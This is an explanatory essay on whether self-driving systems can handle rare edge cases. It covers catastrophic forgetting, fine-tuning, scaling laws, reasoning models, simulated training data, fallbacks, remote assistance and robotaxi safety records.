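A network with two weights can show how overwriting works. Its input is two numbers describing an object in the road. The first is 1 if the object has a crumpled plastic surface, and the second is 1 if it has legs. The network multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. The total sets how hard the car brakes, from 0 to 1. The rare case is a person wrapped in a plastic sheet, for which the input is (1, 1) and the right output is 1. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) produce that output.

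Suppose the developers now train only on the common case, a loose plastic bag. Its input is (1, 0) and the right output is 0, but the network gives 0.5. Training lowers the first weight to 0 but leaves the second unchanged, because the second input number is 0 and so the second weight has no effect on the error. The car no longer brakes for bags, but the output for the person has also dropped, from 1 to 0.5.

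The bag data contained no mistakes, and the network can get both cases right with weights of (0, 1). Training on bags alone never reaches those weights because the error on bags is already zero at (0, 0.5). Training on bags does damage because the two cases share a weight. Large networks share weights among many cases, which is also why training on one case can improve performance on another.

McCloskey and Cohen described this problem in 1989 as "catastrophic interference". Toneva and colleagues reported in 2019 that something similar happens during ordinary training, even when the data stay the same. According to *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (Daga and Ramu, 2026), Toneva's team counted how often a network misclassified an image that it had classified correctly one pass earlier. Many images, once learned, were never misclassified again.

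Training steps that help a network with common classes can make it worse at rare ones. In *FOGO*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after removing 90 percent of the training images from five of the classes. Throughout training, the adjustments that would have helped the rare classes partly opposed those that would have helped the common ones. Early on, the combined adjustment favored the common classes, and each step made the network slightly worse on held-out images of the rare ones. After about 200 steps, when the network had mostly learned the common classes, the combined adjustment began to favor the rare ones.

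Randomly chosen batches normally limit this damage because the rare images keep reappearing. Nguyen and colleagues found that this is not enough when the data are very unbalanced, and developed a training method that stores the directions of earlier useful adjustments and removes the part of each new adjustment that conflicts with them. Compared with Adam and another recent method, it reduced forgetting of the rare classes by about 6 percentage points and improved accuracy on both groups by 2 to 3 points. But a class with a tenth of the usual number of images is still far more common than most driving edge cases.

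Daga and Ramu found less cause for concern when they fine-tuned pretrained networks to classify retinal scans and photographs of birds. Between 55 and 77 percent of the training images stayed correctly classified once the network had first got them right. Among the rest, a correctly classified image had a 2 to 5 percent chance of being lost in any one pass, while a lost image had a 47 to 70 percent chance of being recovered. Showing the networks the most fragile images up to 28 times as often produced no detectable gain, although the experiment could not have detected a gain smaller than about four percentage points.

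Small classes did no worse than large ones in this study. The smallest retinal class, with 19 scans, was the least forgotten. However, the training on scans already compensated for class size, and the bird classes were all about the same size, so neither dataset was well suited to revealing a disadvantage for rare classes.

The recovery rates also depend on keeping the images in the training data. If a company fine-tunes its software only on recordings of the latest failure, the older cases don't reappear in training, as with the network trained only on plastic bags.

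### How fine-tuning can wear away general knowledge

Developers use vision-language models for driving partly because these models have learned about far more of the world than a fleet can record. Such a model may recognize geese on the road even if its driving data contain none. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this ability remains after fine-tuning.

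Their benchmark, Fidelity Driving Bench, has 180,000 driving scenes from 15 sources for training and 1,000 rare scenes for testing. To find the rare scenes, the researchers gave each element of an image a rarity score of roughly log(N/n), where N is the total number of images and n is the number that contain it. If geese appear in 20 of 200,000 images, they score 9.2, whereas something that appears in half the images scores 0.7. They added up the scores for each image, with a correction for images that contain many objects, then checked the roughly 2,500 highest-scoring images by hand and kept 1,000.

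In the test, each model named the objects a driver should notice in a scene. A language model scored the answers, giving one point for a clearly identified object, half a point for a vague mention and nothing for a miss. The rare-object score is the average, as a percentage. The retention rate is the rare-object score after fine-tuning divided by the original model's score. The table also gives scores for answers to questions about traffic and driving decisions.

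| Driving model | Rare objects, before | Rare objects, after | Retention | Traffic questions, before | Traffic questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecogDrive-8B | 55.2 | 41.3 | 74% | 42.4 | 45.5 |
| RecogDrive-2B | 50.8 | 36.1 | 71% | 31.5 | 42.2 |
| ImpromptuVLA-7B | 47.7 | 32.2 | 67.5% | 31.0 | 46.3 |
| ImpromptuVLA-3B | 36.8 | 25.2 | 68.4% | 28.7 | 33.0 |

All four models got better at answering traffic questions but worse at noticing rare objects, the ability that had made vision-language models attractive. Other driving models retained as little as 30 percent of their original score. Models trained on more varied sources generally retained more. In one scene, RecogDrive missed a curb and rocks that the model it was built from had recognized, and planned an unsafe path.

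These scores measure what a model mentions, so they may overstate the loss. A fine-tuned model might still detect the geese but have learned from its driving data to describe only cars, signs and pedestrians. Using different language models as judges hardly changed the ranking of the driving models, but it would not correct for such omissions. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a car would hit the object.

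Another experiment measured the driving of a small vision-language model that first learned from recorded driving and then practiced in the CARLA simulator, with a reward for reaching the destination and a penalty for mistakes such as collisions. Two rounds of practice raised its driving score from 75.85 to 78.04, but after five rounds the score was 73.69, lower than before practice. Its success rate in overtaking tests fell from 76 percent after two rounds to 49 percent after five. The developers attribute the decline to forgetting. Since the model practiced on only 44 routes, it may also have picked up habits that suited only those routes.

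### Replaying old data

The most direct way to prevent overwriting is to keep training on old examples alongside new ones, which researchers call replay. If training the two-weight network alternates between the bag and the person, fully correcting each error, the weights after successive rounds of training on the bag are (0, 0.5), (0, 0.75) and (0, 0.875). The output for the person climbs back toward 1, and the car still ignores bags. According to *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how developers update language models, replay is widely used for such updates and is often effective.

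Large pretrained models seem to need little of it. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which robot models learned ten simulated tasks one after another. Two of the models, π0 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.5 from Nvidia, had been pretrained on large collections of images, text and robot movements, while three smaller models had not.

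When 20 percent of the old data was replayed, the two pretrained models' success rate on earlier tasks fell by less than 3 percentage points on average, while the smaller models' fell by 13 to 25 points. With 2 percent of the old data, the pretrained models lost roughly 10 to 20 points and the smaller ones 40 to 50. Without replay, even the pretrained models lost 56 to 76 points, most of what they had learned.

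Pretraining accounted for only part of the difference. A model with π0's design, trained from scratch, also forgot almost nothing when the researchers replayed 20 percent of the old data, although it learned the tasks less well to begin with. Pretraining helped retention most clearly when there was little old data to replay.

A few steps of further training on an old task often restored skills that had seemed lost, so the network must still have contained much of the relevant knowledge. The same could be true of the rare objects that the driving models stopped mentioning, but Mao and colleagues did not test this. Even if it is, a car on the road can't retrain in time to respond to such an object.

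*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting in robot models trained without replay when researchers combined a large pretrained model, training of a small set of added weights, and reinforcement learning from the model's own attempts. Removing any of the three brought catastrophic forgetting back. Learning from its own attempts probably helps because it keeps a model close to what it already does. The driving model that declined after five rounds of practice also learned from its own attempts, and only its added weights were trained, but its language model was small, with about half a billion parameters. Its decline fits the finding that the pretrained model needs to be large, though one case can't confirm it.

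Replaying old data takes storage and training time. In one small experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, keeping 57 megabytes of old images cut average forgetting from about 15 to 10 percentage points and lengthened training from 7.5 to 8.2 minutes. A fleet records far more data, so a company has to choose which recordings to replay. If it has 50 recordings of costumed pedestrians and replays a random 2 percent of all its recordings, there is a 36 percent chance that it will miss all 50. To avoid this, it has to know which cases are rare and select them deliberately. Developers who start from another company's vision-language model may also have no access to the data from which it learned about geese.

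### Limiting what training can change

If the old data are unavailable, developers can penalize changes to weights that mattered for earlier cases, as in the well-known method elastic weight consolidation (EWC). In the two-weight network, both weights mattered equally for the person in the plastic sheet, so the penalty pulls both toward their old value of 0.5. If the penalty is as strong as the pressure to correct the error on bags, training ends at (0.25, 0.5). The output for the person is then 0.75 instead of 1, and the output for the bag is 0.25 instead of 0. A stronger penalty makes the output for the person more accurate and the output for the bag less accurate, and a weaker one does the reverse. No strength leads to the solution (0, 1), because reaching it requires both weights to change and the penalty treats them separately.

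EWC did little for the pretrained robot models. On one set of tasks, it reduced π0's average loss from 70 to 61 percentage points, but GR00T's rose from 75 to 77. Penalizing changes in a model's output can work better, since it lets the weights change as long as the behavior stays similar. When the small driving model was trained in the simulator, its driving score after two rounds was 78.04 with such a penalty and 74.73 without it.

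Adapters are the added weights in the robot experiments. Developers freeze the original network and train only a small correction to it. In the usual version, called LoRA, the correction to a square table of d × d weights is the product of two narrow tables, d × r and r × d. If d is 4,096 and r is 16, developers train about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the original model, but an active adapter can change the response to any input, including ones the original model handled well.

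Mao and colleagues observed this in six models that they fine-tuned with LoRA. The models retained only 43 to 71 percent of their rare-object scores, and four also got worse at traffic questions. For one model, retention was almost the same with LoRA (64.6 percent) as with retraining all the weights (64.3 percent). Their own method keeps the original weights frozen and selects among several specialized adapters according to the scene. It raised retention to 79 percent and the score on traffic questions from 28.7 to 41.0, but the model still detected fewer rare objects than before fine-tuning.

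### Repairing hard cases and checking the old ones

*Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes R2SE, a method that combines several of these remedies to repair an end-to-end driving model. The researchers first trained a model on recorded human driving, then scored it on every training scene and selected the hardest 1 percent. They trained several adapters on a mix of those scenes and ordinary ones, using rewards and penalties while continuing to train them to imitate human drivers. When the system drives, it compares the paths the adapters propose. If the amount of disagreement suggests that the scene is unlike the hard cases, the system uses the original model instead.

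On 12,146 test scenes, the driving score rose from 87.0 to 91.6 out of 100. Without either the continued imitation or the option of returning to the original model, it reached only 87.9. With the imitation but without that option, it reached 89.7. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the parts of the method that preserve the model's existing abilities. The system still has to detect which scenes need the adapters, and it may do so least reliably in unfamiliar ones.

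Liu and colleagues also measured a forget rate, the share of test scenes on which a new version scores lower than the old one. R2SE's forget rate was 41 percent lower than that of full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. EWC also limited forgetting in general, but it left the largest number of hard cases unsolved and needed more than four times as much computation.

Repairs with R2SE still had side effects. In a separate test in the CARLA simulator, it raised the success rate in emergency braking from 83 to 90 percent, but the rate in merging fell from 59 to 53 percent. An overall score can hide such a loss. If an update improves 1,000 scenes by ten points each and worsens 500 by the same amount, the average still rises.

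Engineers can catch these losses with regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after every change. This lets a company reject or rework an update before it reaches the road, but it doesn't prevent forgetting. The tests take computing time, and engineers have to maintain them as the software and its sensors change.

The fourth premise therefore describes a risk that depends on how developers train a network. If they train it only on new failures, it will probably lose older skills. If they start from a large pretrained model, replay old data and rerun old tests, they can avoid much of the loss. Abilities that nobody has tested are the hardest to protect. A network may handle a child in a dinosaur costume correctly because it generalized from other pedestrians, and an update could remove that ability without causing any test to fail.

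## Whether a system that generalizes needs a list

An endless supply of new cases does not prove that a driving system will fail, because the system may have learned something that extends to cases it has never encountered. A pupil who has learned to add doesn't need a list of sums. People learn to drive in tens of hours, and most of them later cope with a mattress on the freeway or a parade without having practiced either.

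A system can get every practice case right without having learned the general rule. Suppose a pupil has practiced only sums without carrying, such as 12 + 5. The rule "add each column and drop any carry" gets all of them right, but it makes 17 + 5 equal 12. Only a new kind of sum, one that requires carrying, can show whether the pupil has learned this rule or the correct one.

### Physics, customs and local knowledge

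Some parts of driving follow general rules, as addition does. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs 6.25 meters to stop from 10 m/s, 25 meters from 20 m/s and 56.25 meters from 30 m/s, because the distance grows with the square of the speed. A network that has learned this relation needs no examples at 30 m/s. One that has fitted a straight line to the two lower speeds would predict 43.75 meters, and the car would stop 12.5 meters past that point. Geometry also generalizes, since a parked truck hides whatever is behind it in every city.

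A learner has to get each traffic convention from examples or an explanation, because conventions don't follow from general principles. Nothing about the shape or speed of a school bus, for example, implies that oncoming traffic must stop for it. But a state has a limited number of traffic rules, and its driver's handbook explains most of them, so a vision-language model may have learned them from text. Handbooks seldom include local knowledge, such as which underpass floods first.

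Human drivers show that good generalization is possible, but not that a particular way of training a machine will produce it. People start driving lessons with years of everyday knowledge. Developers are trying to give machines equivalent knowledge by collecting more driving data, training models to reason about a scene, and generating scenes that no fleet has recorded.

### What more data has achieved

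In a scaling study, researchers train many versions of a model with increasing amounts of data and computing, and measure how quickly the errors fall. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports one such study at Waymo, based on recordings of 5.6 million miles of human driving. Each of the 84 models predicted eleven seconds of road users' movements from the previous five seconds, the road layout and the traffic lights. The computing used for training varied more than a hundredfold.

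The prediction error L fell as the computing C increased, and this formula fitted the results:

L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks toward zero as computing increases, leaving L∞, a floor that more computing would not remove. The formula fitted significantly better with this floor than without it. Part of the floor may be real unpredictability, since nobody can know which way a pedestrian will turn. But Baniodeh and colleagues think the main causes are more likely to be the limited data, the overlap between training examples and the simplified description of each scene.

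The models also drove a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time, because better prediction does not guarantee better driving. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or went much farther or much less far than the human driver had. Failures also fell toward a floor as computing increased. This is good evidence that scale improves driving as well as prediction.

The study is weaker evidence about edge cases. Its simulated scenes came from driving logs that Waymo had searched for interesting and varied moments, but it doesn't report results for kinds of situation missing from the training data. The models also received every object's position and size from other software, so the study didn't test whether they could recognize something unusual, such as a dinosaur costume. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that the range of computing power they tested was too narrow to establish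 a law for driving failures.

One of their smaller experiments did withhold the driving of Waymo's own car from training. The models learned only from the movements of other road users, then predicted the Waymo car's movements reasonably well. Ten miles of observing others were as useful as two to three miles of recordings that included the car's own driving. Much of what the models learned was therefore not specific to one driver, although Waymo's cars made all the recordings.

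Several studies have found that the choice of data matters as well as the amount. Baniodeh and colleagues describe an earlier study of about 30,000 hours of driving, in which adding more rare scenarios brought significant gains. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sorted driving data into groups, estimated how much each group would improve the system's scores, and kept adding data from the most useful one. Their method beat other ways of choosing data while using up to 80 percent less data. According to Tech Brew, Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said in 2026 that less than 1 percent of the data from its fleet is helpful.

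These results support both sides. A model that improves faster on well-chosen data can get by with far less data than Mobileye's calculation for undirected data suggests. But someone has to decide how to group the data and which scores to improve, and the model won't get extra data for a weakness that no score measures.

### Karpathy's nines and Tesla's fleet

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, distrusts early success. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he had a perfect drive in a Waymo car in about 2014 and thought then that the technology was very close. He now describes progress as a "march of nines", in which getting from 90 to 99 percent reliability takes as much work as getting from 99 to 99.9. He estimates that the team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla.

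Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same amount of work is optimistic, because it means six nines take only six times as much work as one. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.3, each further nine would take about 2,200 times as much data as the company already had. Both can be true because Karpathy was counting engineering work, which includes finding better data and patching what he calls "pockets of behavior". His rule therefore assumes that the patching continues.

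Patel suggested to Karpathy that much of the early work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, and that pretrained models now supply both without that work. Karpathy wasn't sure how much they supply, and doubted that developers were getting "magical generalization". He still expects Tesla's approach, which relies on cameras and a very large number of customers' cars, to scale better than Waymo's.

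Tesla is the best available test of whether having a lot of data is enough. It had 1.74 million active subscriptions to its supervised driving system in October 2026, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026), so it can draw on far more driving than any robotaxi fleet. Its own robotaxis began operating in Austin in 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs counts nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November of that year, compared with one per 200,000 miles for human drivers after allowing for crashes not reported to the police.

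That comparison is probably too harsh, because Tesla's reports include contacts so minor that few drivers would report them. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes one with an SUV at 0.4 miles per hour. The Cybercab is Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, which began carrying passengers in Austin in September 2026. It was driverless in four of its eight reported crashes and had a human supervisor in the other four. Most were minor, but one at 5 miles per hour in Austin led to hospital treatment.

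Compton (2026) reports in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* that Tesla announced in July 2026 that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a supervisor and with "zero notable incidents". By October the total was nearly two million miles. Human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates would average about 0.4 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, so even a perfect record would be little evidence of how often Tesla's robotaxis have serious crashes.

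Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's self-driving work, said in October that he saw a clear path to millions of vehicles. ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026) reports that he also called the main obstacles to expansion technical and expected them to become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027. By October, Waymo had driven over a hundred times as many driverless miles as Tesla, though Tesla should have been ahead if the quantity of recorded driving were decisive. But Tesla also uses fewer kinds of sensor and began driverless service later, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of data.

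### Reasoning at the moment of driving

Ed Olson of May Mobility compares collecting edge cases to playing Pokémon. He told Tech Brew that trying to catch every case before it matters fails because new situations keep arriving. A 16-year-old fresh from driving lessons has seen very little but can reason through an unfamiliar scene. Olson says a car that learned by rote would need hundreds of millions of miles of data, and he thinks one that understood how people behave would need much less.

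Nvidia is trying to build such a car with its Alpamayo models. They generate a short text about the scene and what the car should do, then a path to follow. If a lane is blocked, the text might be "the right side of my lane is closed, so I will slow down and steer left". Ordinary driving rarely shows whether this helps, so researchers have assembled collections of rare scenes. Waymo's collection for end-to-end driving has 4,021 scenes but no written reasoning.

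*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) introduced KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 scenes recorded over two years. It includes accidents, road closures, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 kilometers per hour. Each model receives the camera images and an instruction, then proposes a path. The path scores up to 10 points if it is close to an expert's, up to 7 if its speed is wrong, up to 4 if it is safe but ignores the instruction, and 0 if it leads to a crash.

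The researchers also extracted the steering and speed changes described in each model's text and compared them with the model's path. They then used a simple motion model to turn the described actions into a second path and scored that too. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Score of its own path | Scenes where the path matched all described actions | Score of the described actions |
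|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD (no reasoning text) | 3.29 | – | – |
| DMAD (no reasoning text) | 3.52 | – | – |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 29% | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 39% | 4.42 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 4.40 | 44% | 4.55 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 16% | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 14% | 4.69 |

Across the ten reasoning models in the study, the path departed from at least one described action in 50 to 97 percent of scenes. For example, a model might generate text that describes slowing and steering left, then a path that continues straight at the same speed. This measure is strict because one mismatch is enough to count a scene. Between half and about three-quarters of the individual actions described appeared in the path.

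For eight of the ten models, the actions the model described in text scored higher than the path it produced. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models plan better than they drive, and suggest using the text as commands for conventional control software. The other two, both Alpamayo models, produced the best paths, and following their text would have made those paths worse.

The likely explanation is that the part of the network that produces the path can use the camera images directly and largely bypass the text. When the researchers hid the reasoning from Alpamayo 2's path generator, the model's score rose slightly, from 5.06 to 5.10. When they made the text nonsensical, both Alpamayo models still produced mostly sensible paths. Alpamayo's lead therefore probably comes from its training or design rather than the reasoning it writes out in a given scene. The researchers scored each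 path without simulating how other traffic would respond, so the scores are only a rough guide to how the models would drive.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a cleaner comparison in *nuReasoning*. They collected 20,000 clips from four US cities, keeping only those in which something unusual should change what the car does. An elephant in a field beside the road would not qualify. The clips come with checked explanations of where things are, why the driver acted as they did, and what would have happened otherwise. They trained versions of one model on the same driving data, with and without these explanations.

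| Version | Planning score (0–100) | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Driving only | 64.98 | 1.94 m |
| With explanations of decisions | 70.91 | 1.68 m |
| With all three kinds of explanation | 73.09 | 1.56 m |

None of these versions wrote out reasoning while planning. A separate version that did scored 70.23, slightly below its counterpart's 70.91, and took 1.7 seconds per plan instead of 0.2. A car traveling at 15 m/s covers about 26 meters in 1.7 seconds. Training on explanations helped, which supports Olson's view that understanding can replace some data, but these results do not support having a car reason through a scene in words before it acts.

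Half the weight in the planning score goes to how closely the path resembles the human driver's, so safety improved less than the total score. The collision-avoidance score rose from 94.9 to 96.3. The same weighting lowered the total for Alpamayo 1.5, which the team tested without training it on their clips. It came last with 50.45, but its collision-avoidance score of 90.3 was in the range of three older models trained on the clips.

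### Training on scenes that never happened

Waymo built its World Model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Most driving simulators are trained only on a company's own recordings. Genie 3 can generate scenes that Waymo's fleet has never recorded, such as a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture or a tumbleweed the size of a car. Waymo has adapted it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can also rerun a recorded drive with the car making a different decision, or convert a dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

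This partly answers Koopman's point that engineers have to know what to put in a simulator, because they can ask for "a flood" and get many versions without specifying every detail. But a generated flood can look convincing and still have the wrong depth, and software trained on it could misjudge when water is too deep to drive through. Waymo describes the scenes as preparation for rare events but gives no measurement of whether they have improved its cars' driving. It published the flooded cul-de-sac scene in February 2026, two months before one of its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio. Nobody outside the company knows whether that car's software had trained on simulated floods.

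Published experiments show gains, but not yet on real roads. In *RoboTron-Sim*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2025) used the CARLA simulator to produce about 47,600 training samples, with far more night, rain and turning than their 28,100 real samples. They also simulated 13 kinds of dangerous event, such as a pedestrian stepping out suddenly. They measured how closely a model's planned path matched the real driver's in recorded scenes.

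Mixing the two kinds of data reduced an older driving model's error in hard scenes by about 1 percent. The same mixture cut the error of a model built on a pretrained language model from 1.03 to 0.91 meters. The researchers then gave the model each scene's city, whether the scene was simulated, and the exact position of each camera. With these additions, the error in hard scenes fell by 48 percent and the collision rate by 46 percent. Broad pretraining apparently helped the model separate what was true of driving from what was true only of the simulator. But "hard" here mostly means dark or wet, and the model's steering never changed what happened next.

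*OpenLongTail* (2026) tested driving with such consequences in a simulator. The system turns ordinary single-camera videos into scenes with several synchronized views, and driving models trained on these scenes handled rare events better. The benefit depended more on how closely the source videos resembled the rare events in the test than on the number of videos. Generated scenes are therefore an efficient way to prepare for a weakness, but a developer still has to know roughly what the weakness is.

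### What would count as evidence

In his August 2023 essay *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued, like Lehman and colleagues, that however much data these systems train on, "there's always something new" on the road that the data doesn't cover. A person who has never driven near a parade sees a lot of people and decides to wait, but a car may be unable to match the crowd to any of its categories. Marcus wanted developers to look for methods that reason, not to add more data. He conceded that snow and rain, which he had used as examples in 2016, had become less of a problem.

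Marcus is right that new things will keep appearing. The danger depends on how much worse a car does when they appear. Suppose a share q of driving involves kinds of situations missing from the training data, and the car fails k times as often in them as elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is then 1 − q + qk times what it would be if it handled those situations as well as the rest. If q is 1 percent and k is 10, the rate rises by only 9 percent. If k is 1,000, the rate is about 11 times as high. A car can therefore generalize imperfectly and still be safe without a complete list, but its developers have to know k.

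As with Mobileye's classes, developers could withhold one kind of situation, such as roadworks, from training and compare the resulting model with one trained on it. They would have to repeat this for many kinds, since a model might generalize well to roadworks but badly to hand signals. So even a system that could drive without a list would need one for its tests. Pretrained models are harder to test this way, because their web data may contain the situation the developers meant to withhold.

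Ghosh and colleagues came close to such a test when they ran planners trained on a million ordinary scenes through roadworks. In traffic that responded to the car, the three purely learned planners scored between 18 and 40 out of 100. A program of hand-written rules scored 54, although it had no rules for roadworks. Adding a rule-based safety check to one of the learned planners, Pluto, raised its score from 40 to 60. General rules about lanes and distances worked better in roadworks than what these networks had learned from examples. Ghosh and colleagues think better coverage of roadworks in training would help the learned planners. The networks had much less data than Waymo's, so the result doesn't show that a larger network would fail in the same way.

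A second test is how well a model drives in new places. Huang and colleagues trained their model on NAVSIM, an established collection of mostly routine driving, and tested it on their own clips of rare scenes. It scored 52.6, while the same model trained on their clips without explanations scored 65.0. A model trained on the rare scenes scored 72.7 on NAVSIM, while one trained on NAVSIM scored 82.0. Skill carried over in both directions, but with a clear loss, some of which may come from differences in cameras and scoring.

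Robotaxi companies run this experiment whenever they expand to a new city. Tesla began unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston in April 2026 and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, according to The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows*. The most useful evidence would compare the failure rate in each new city's first weeks, before the software had trained on local recordings, with the rate in Austin over the same weeks. If a company spends months collecting data in a city before it opens there, its record in that city is poor evidence of generalization.

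Changes over time are harder to test on the road, because companies don't want to keep old software in service to see when it fails. A company with a long archive of recordings could instead train a network only on driving up to the end of 2023, then test it in simulation on scenes from each month since. If failures rose steadily, the world would be changing faster than the network could generalize. A flat failure rate over three years, including the months when new kinds of vehicle and roadworks equipment appeared, would be much better evidence against Marcus than a high score on a random sample of driving from the same period as the training data.

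## Fallbacks, human help and the safety record

A car doesn't have to handle every situation if it can recognize the ones it can't handle and do something safe instead. Human drivers also slow down when they can't make sense of the scene ahead, which usually gives them time to work it out. This second reply to the argument requires less capable software than generalization does, because a car can stop short of a farmers market without understanding what a farmers market is.

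The reply depends on the software detecting that something is unfamiliar, slowing down or stopping without creating a new danger, and getting an answer from a person if it still can't proceed. These steps don't have to be perfect. Suppose the software detects 95 percent of the situations it would otherwise mishandle, and the stop and the person's answer are each right 99 percent of the time. About 7 percent of those situations still go wrong. Companies can also restrict the operational design domain so that fewer such situations come up.

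### Noticing an unfamiliar situation

The simplest warning is low confidence. A network that classifies objects gives each category a score, then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total to get percentages that add up to 100. If the only categories are "road sign" and "person" and "road sign" scores 4 points higher, it gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or about 98 percent. Engineers can set a threshold, such as 90 percent, below which the car slows down or requests help.

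Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be over-confident in edge cases, and the way a network calculates its confidence helps explain why. Suppose a network trained on fair-weather data has learned that yellow objects are signs, so that more yellow raises the score for "sign" further above the other categories. It could then classify a child in a bright yellow raincoat as a sign with 98 percent confidence. The percentages only compare the categories with one another. They add up to 100 even if no category fits, and they don't measure how closely the object resembles anything in the training data.

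Another method is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their outputs. The networks tend to agree on familiar scenes, where the data largely determine the output, but may differ on unfamiliar ones. The repair method R2SE similarly uses disagreement among its adapters, which added about two points to its driving score on recorded scenes. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If all of them have learned that yellow means a sign, they will all classify the raincoat as a sign, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

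Software can also measure how far a scene is from the training data, using the list of numbers that represents the scene inside the network. In Koopman's chart of road surfaces, this would flag the frozen road but probably miss a patch of oil that looks like dry road. It might also miss a stop sign in a worker's hand, since the worker, the pole and the sign are all familiar.

With each method, engineers have to choose how sensitive to make the detector. Suppose one moment in 100,000 is beyond the car's abilities, and the detector catches 95 percent of those moments but also flags 0.1 percent of ordinary ones. In 100 million moments, it would catch 950 real problems, miss 50 and raise about 100,000 false alarms. A car that stopped at every alarm would block traffic unnecessarily about a hundred times for each real problem. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it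 would miss more real problems. Koopman considers detection far from solved.

### Stopping safely and staying within limits

A fallback maneuver is what a vehicle does when it can't continue normally. Stopping in the lane is usually safe on a quiet street, but on a freeway another vehicle may hit the car from behind, and on any road the car may block an ambulance. Koopman and Widen cite 74 incidents in which, according to San Francisco's fire department, robotaxis interfered with its work. Nobody showed definitively that any of these harmed a person, but delaying a fire crew is risky. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car first has to find a space and check that nothing is in the way. Choosing the right fallback can therefore require some of the same understanding that the car lacked when it couldn't continue.

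Restricting the operational design domain avoids some of these decisions. Waymo has done this by keeping its cars off freeways and adding weather limits after one of them drove into floodwater. With most machines, a human operator enforces such limits, such as a pilot who decides not to fly in extreme weather. Koopman and Widen point out that a driverless vehicle has to enforce them itself, even when conditions change suddenly during a trip.

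### Four conditions for remote assistance

Koopman thinks robotaxis are not yet viable for general use without remote assistants, except under very tight restrictions. He says four things have to go right for the combination of computer and human to be safe.

The car has to request help in time. If its software misjudges a situation with high confidence, the car drives on without alerting anyone. When the car does request help, a human assistant has to understand the scene, which may mean reviewing what happened before the request. Live video may not show whether a person on the ground tripped or was hit, or whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.

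The assistant also needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds, and a company may not allow its staff to move a car remotely. Finally, the assistant has to be right, because a car that can't tell the color of a traffic light has no good way to check the answer it gets. In Austin, an assistant's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus.

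The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked seven US companies about their remote assistants. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. According to Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), the Chinese company WeRide had 40 cars per operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, and its competitor Pony AI has 20. In Saudi Arabia, however, WeRide has one operator for every three cars.

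If a request takes 30 seconds to answer, 70 assistants can handle 140 a minute, enough for each of 3,000 cars to send one about every 21 minutes. None of the seven companies told Markey how often their assistants step in, so outsiders can't tell how close Waymo usually comes to that limit. They also can't tell whether a company with more cars per assistant has better software or cars that request help less often than they should.

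### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software misread the impact and lost track of the person. The car then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian underneath it for 20 feet, according to *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026).

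After a minor collision, pulling over is a reasonable fallback because it gets the car out of traffic. In this case, the car was right to stop, but it then pulled over and dragged the pedestrian along the road. Remote assistance could have prevented this only if the car had stayed still until someone had looked at the scene and responded. That person would also have needed to see, or work out from the earlier video, that the pedestrian was under the car.

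The crash involved an unusual sequence of events that a list of test scenarios might easily have lacked. According to Koopman and Widen, Cruise tried to present it as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen. But a rule that a car must not move after hitting someone until it has located that person would have covered the case, however the person came to be in the road.

California regulators revoked Cruise's permit and fined the company after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about what happened. Cruise paid the pedestrian a settlement of about $10 million, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

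### San Francisco's power cut

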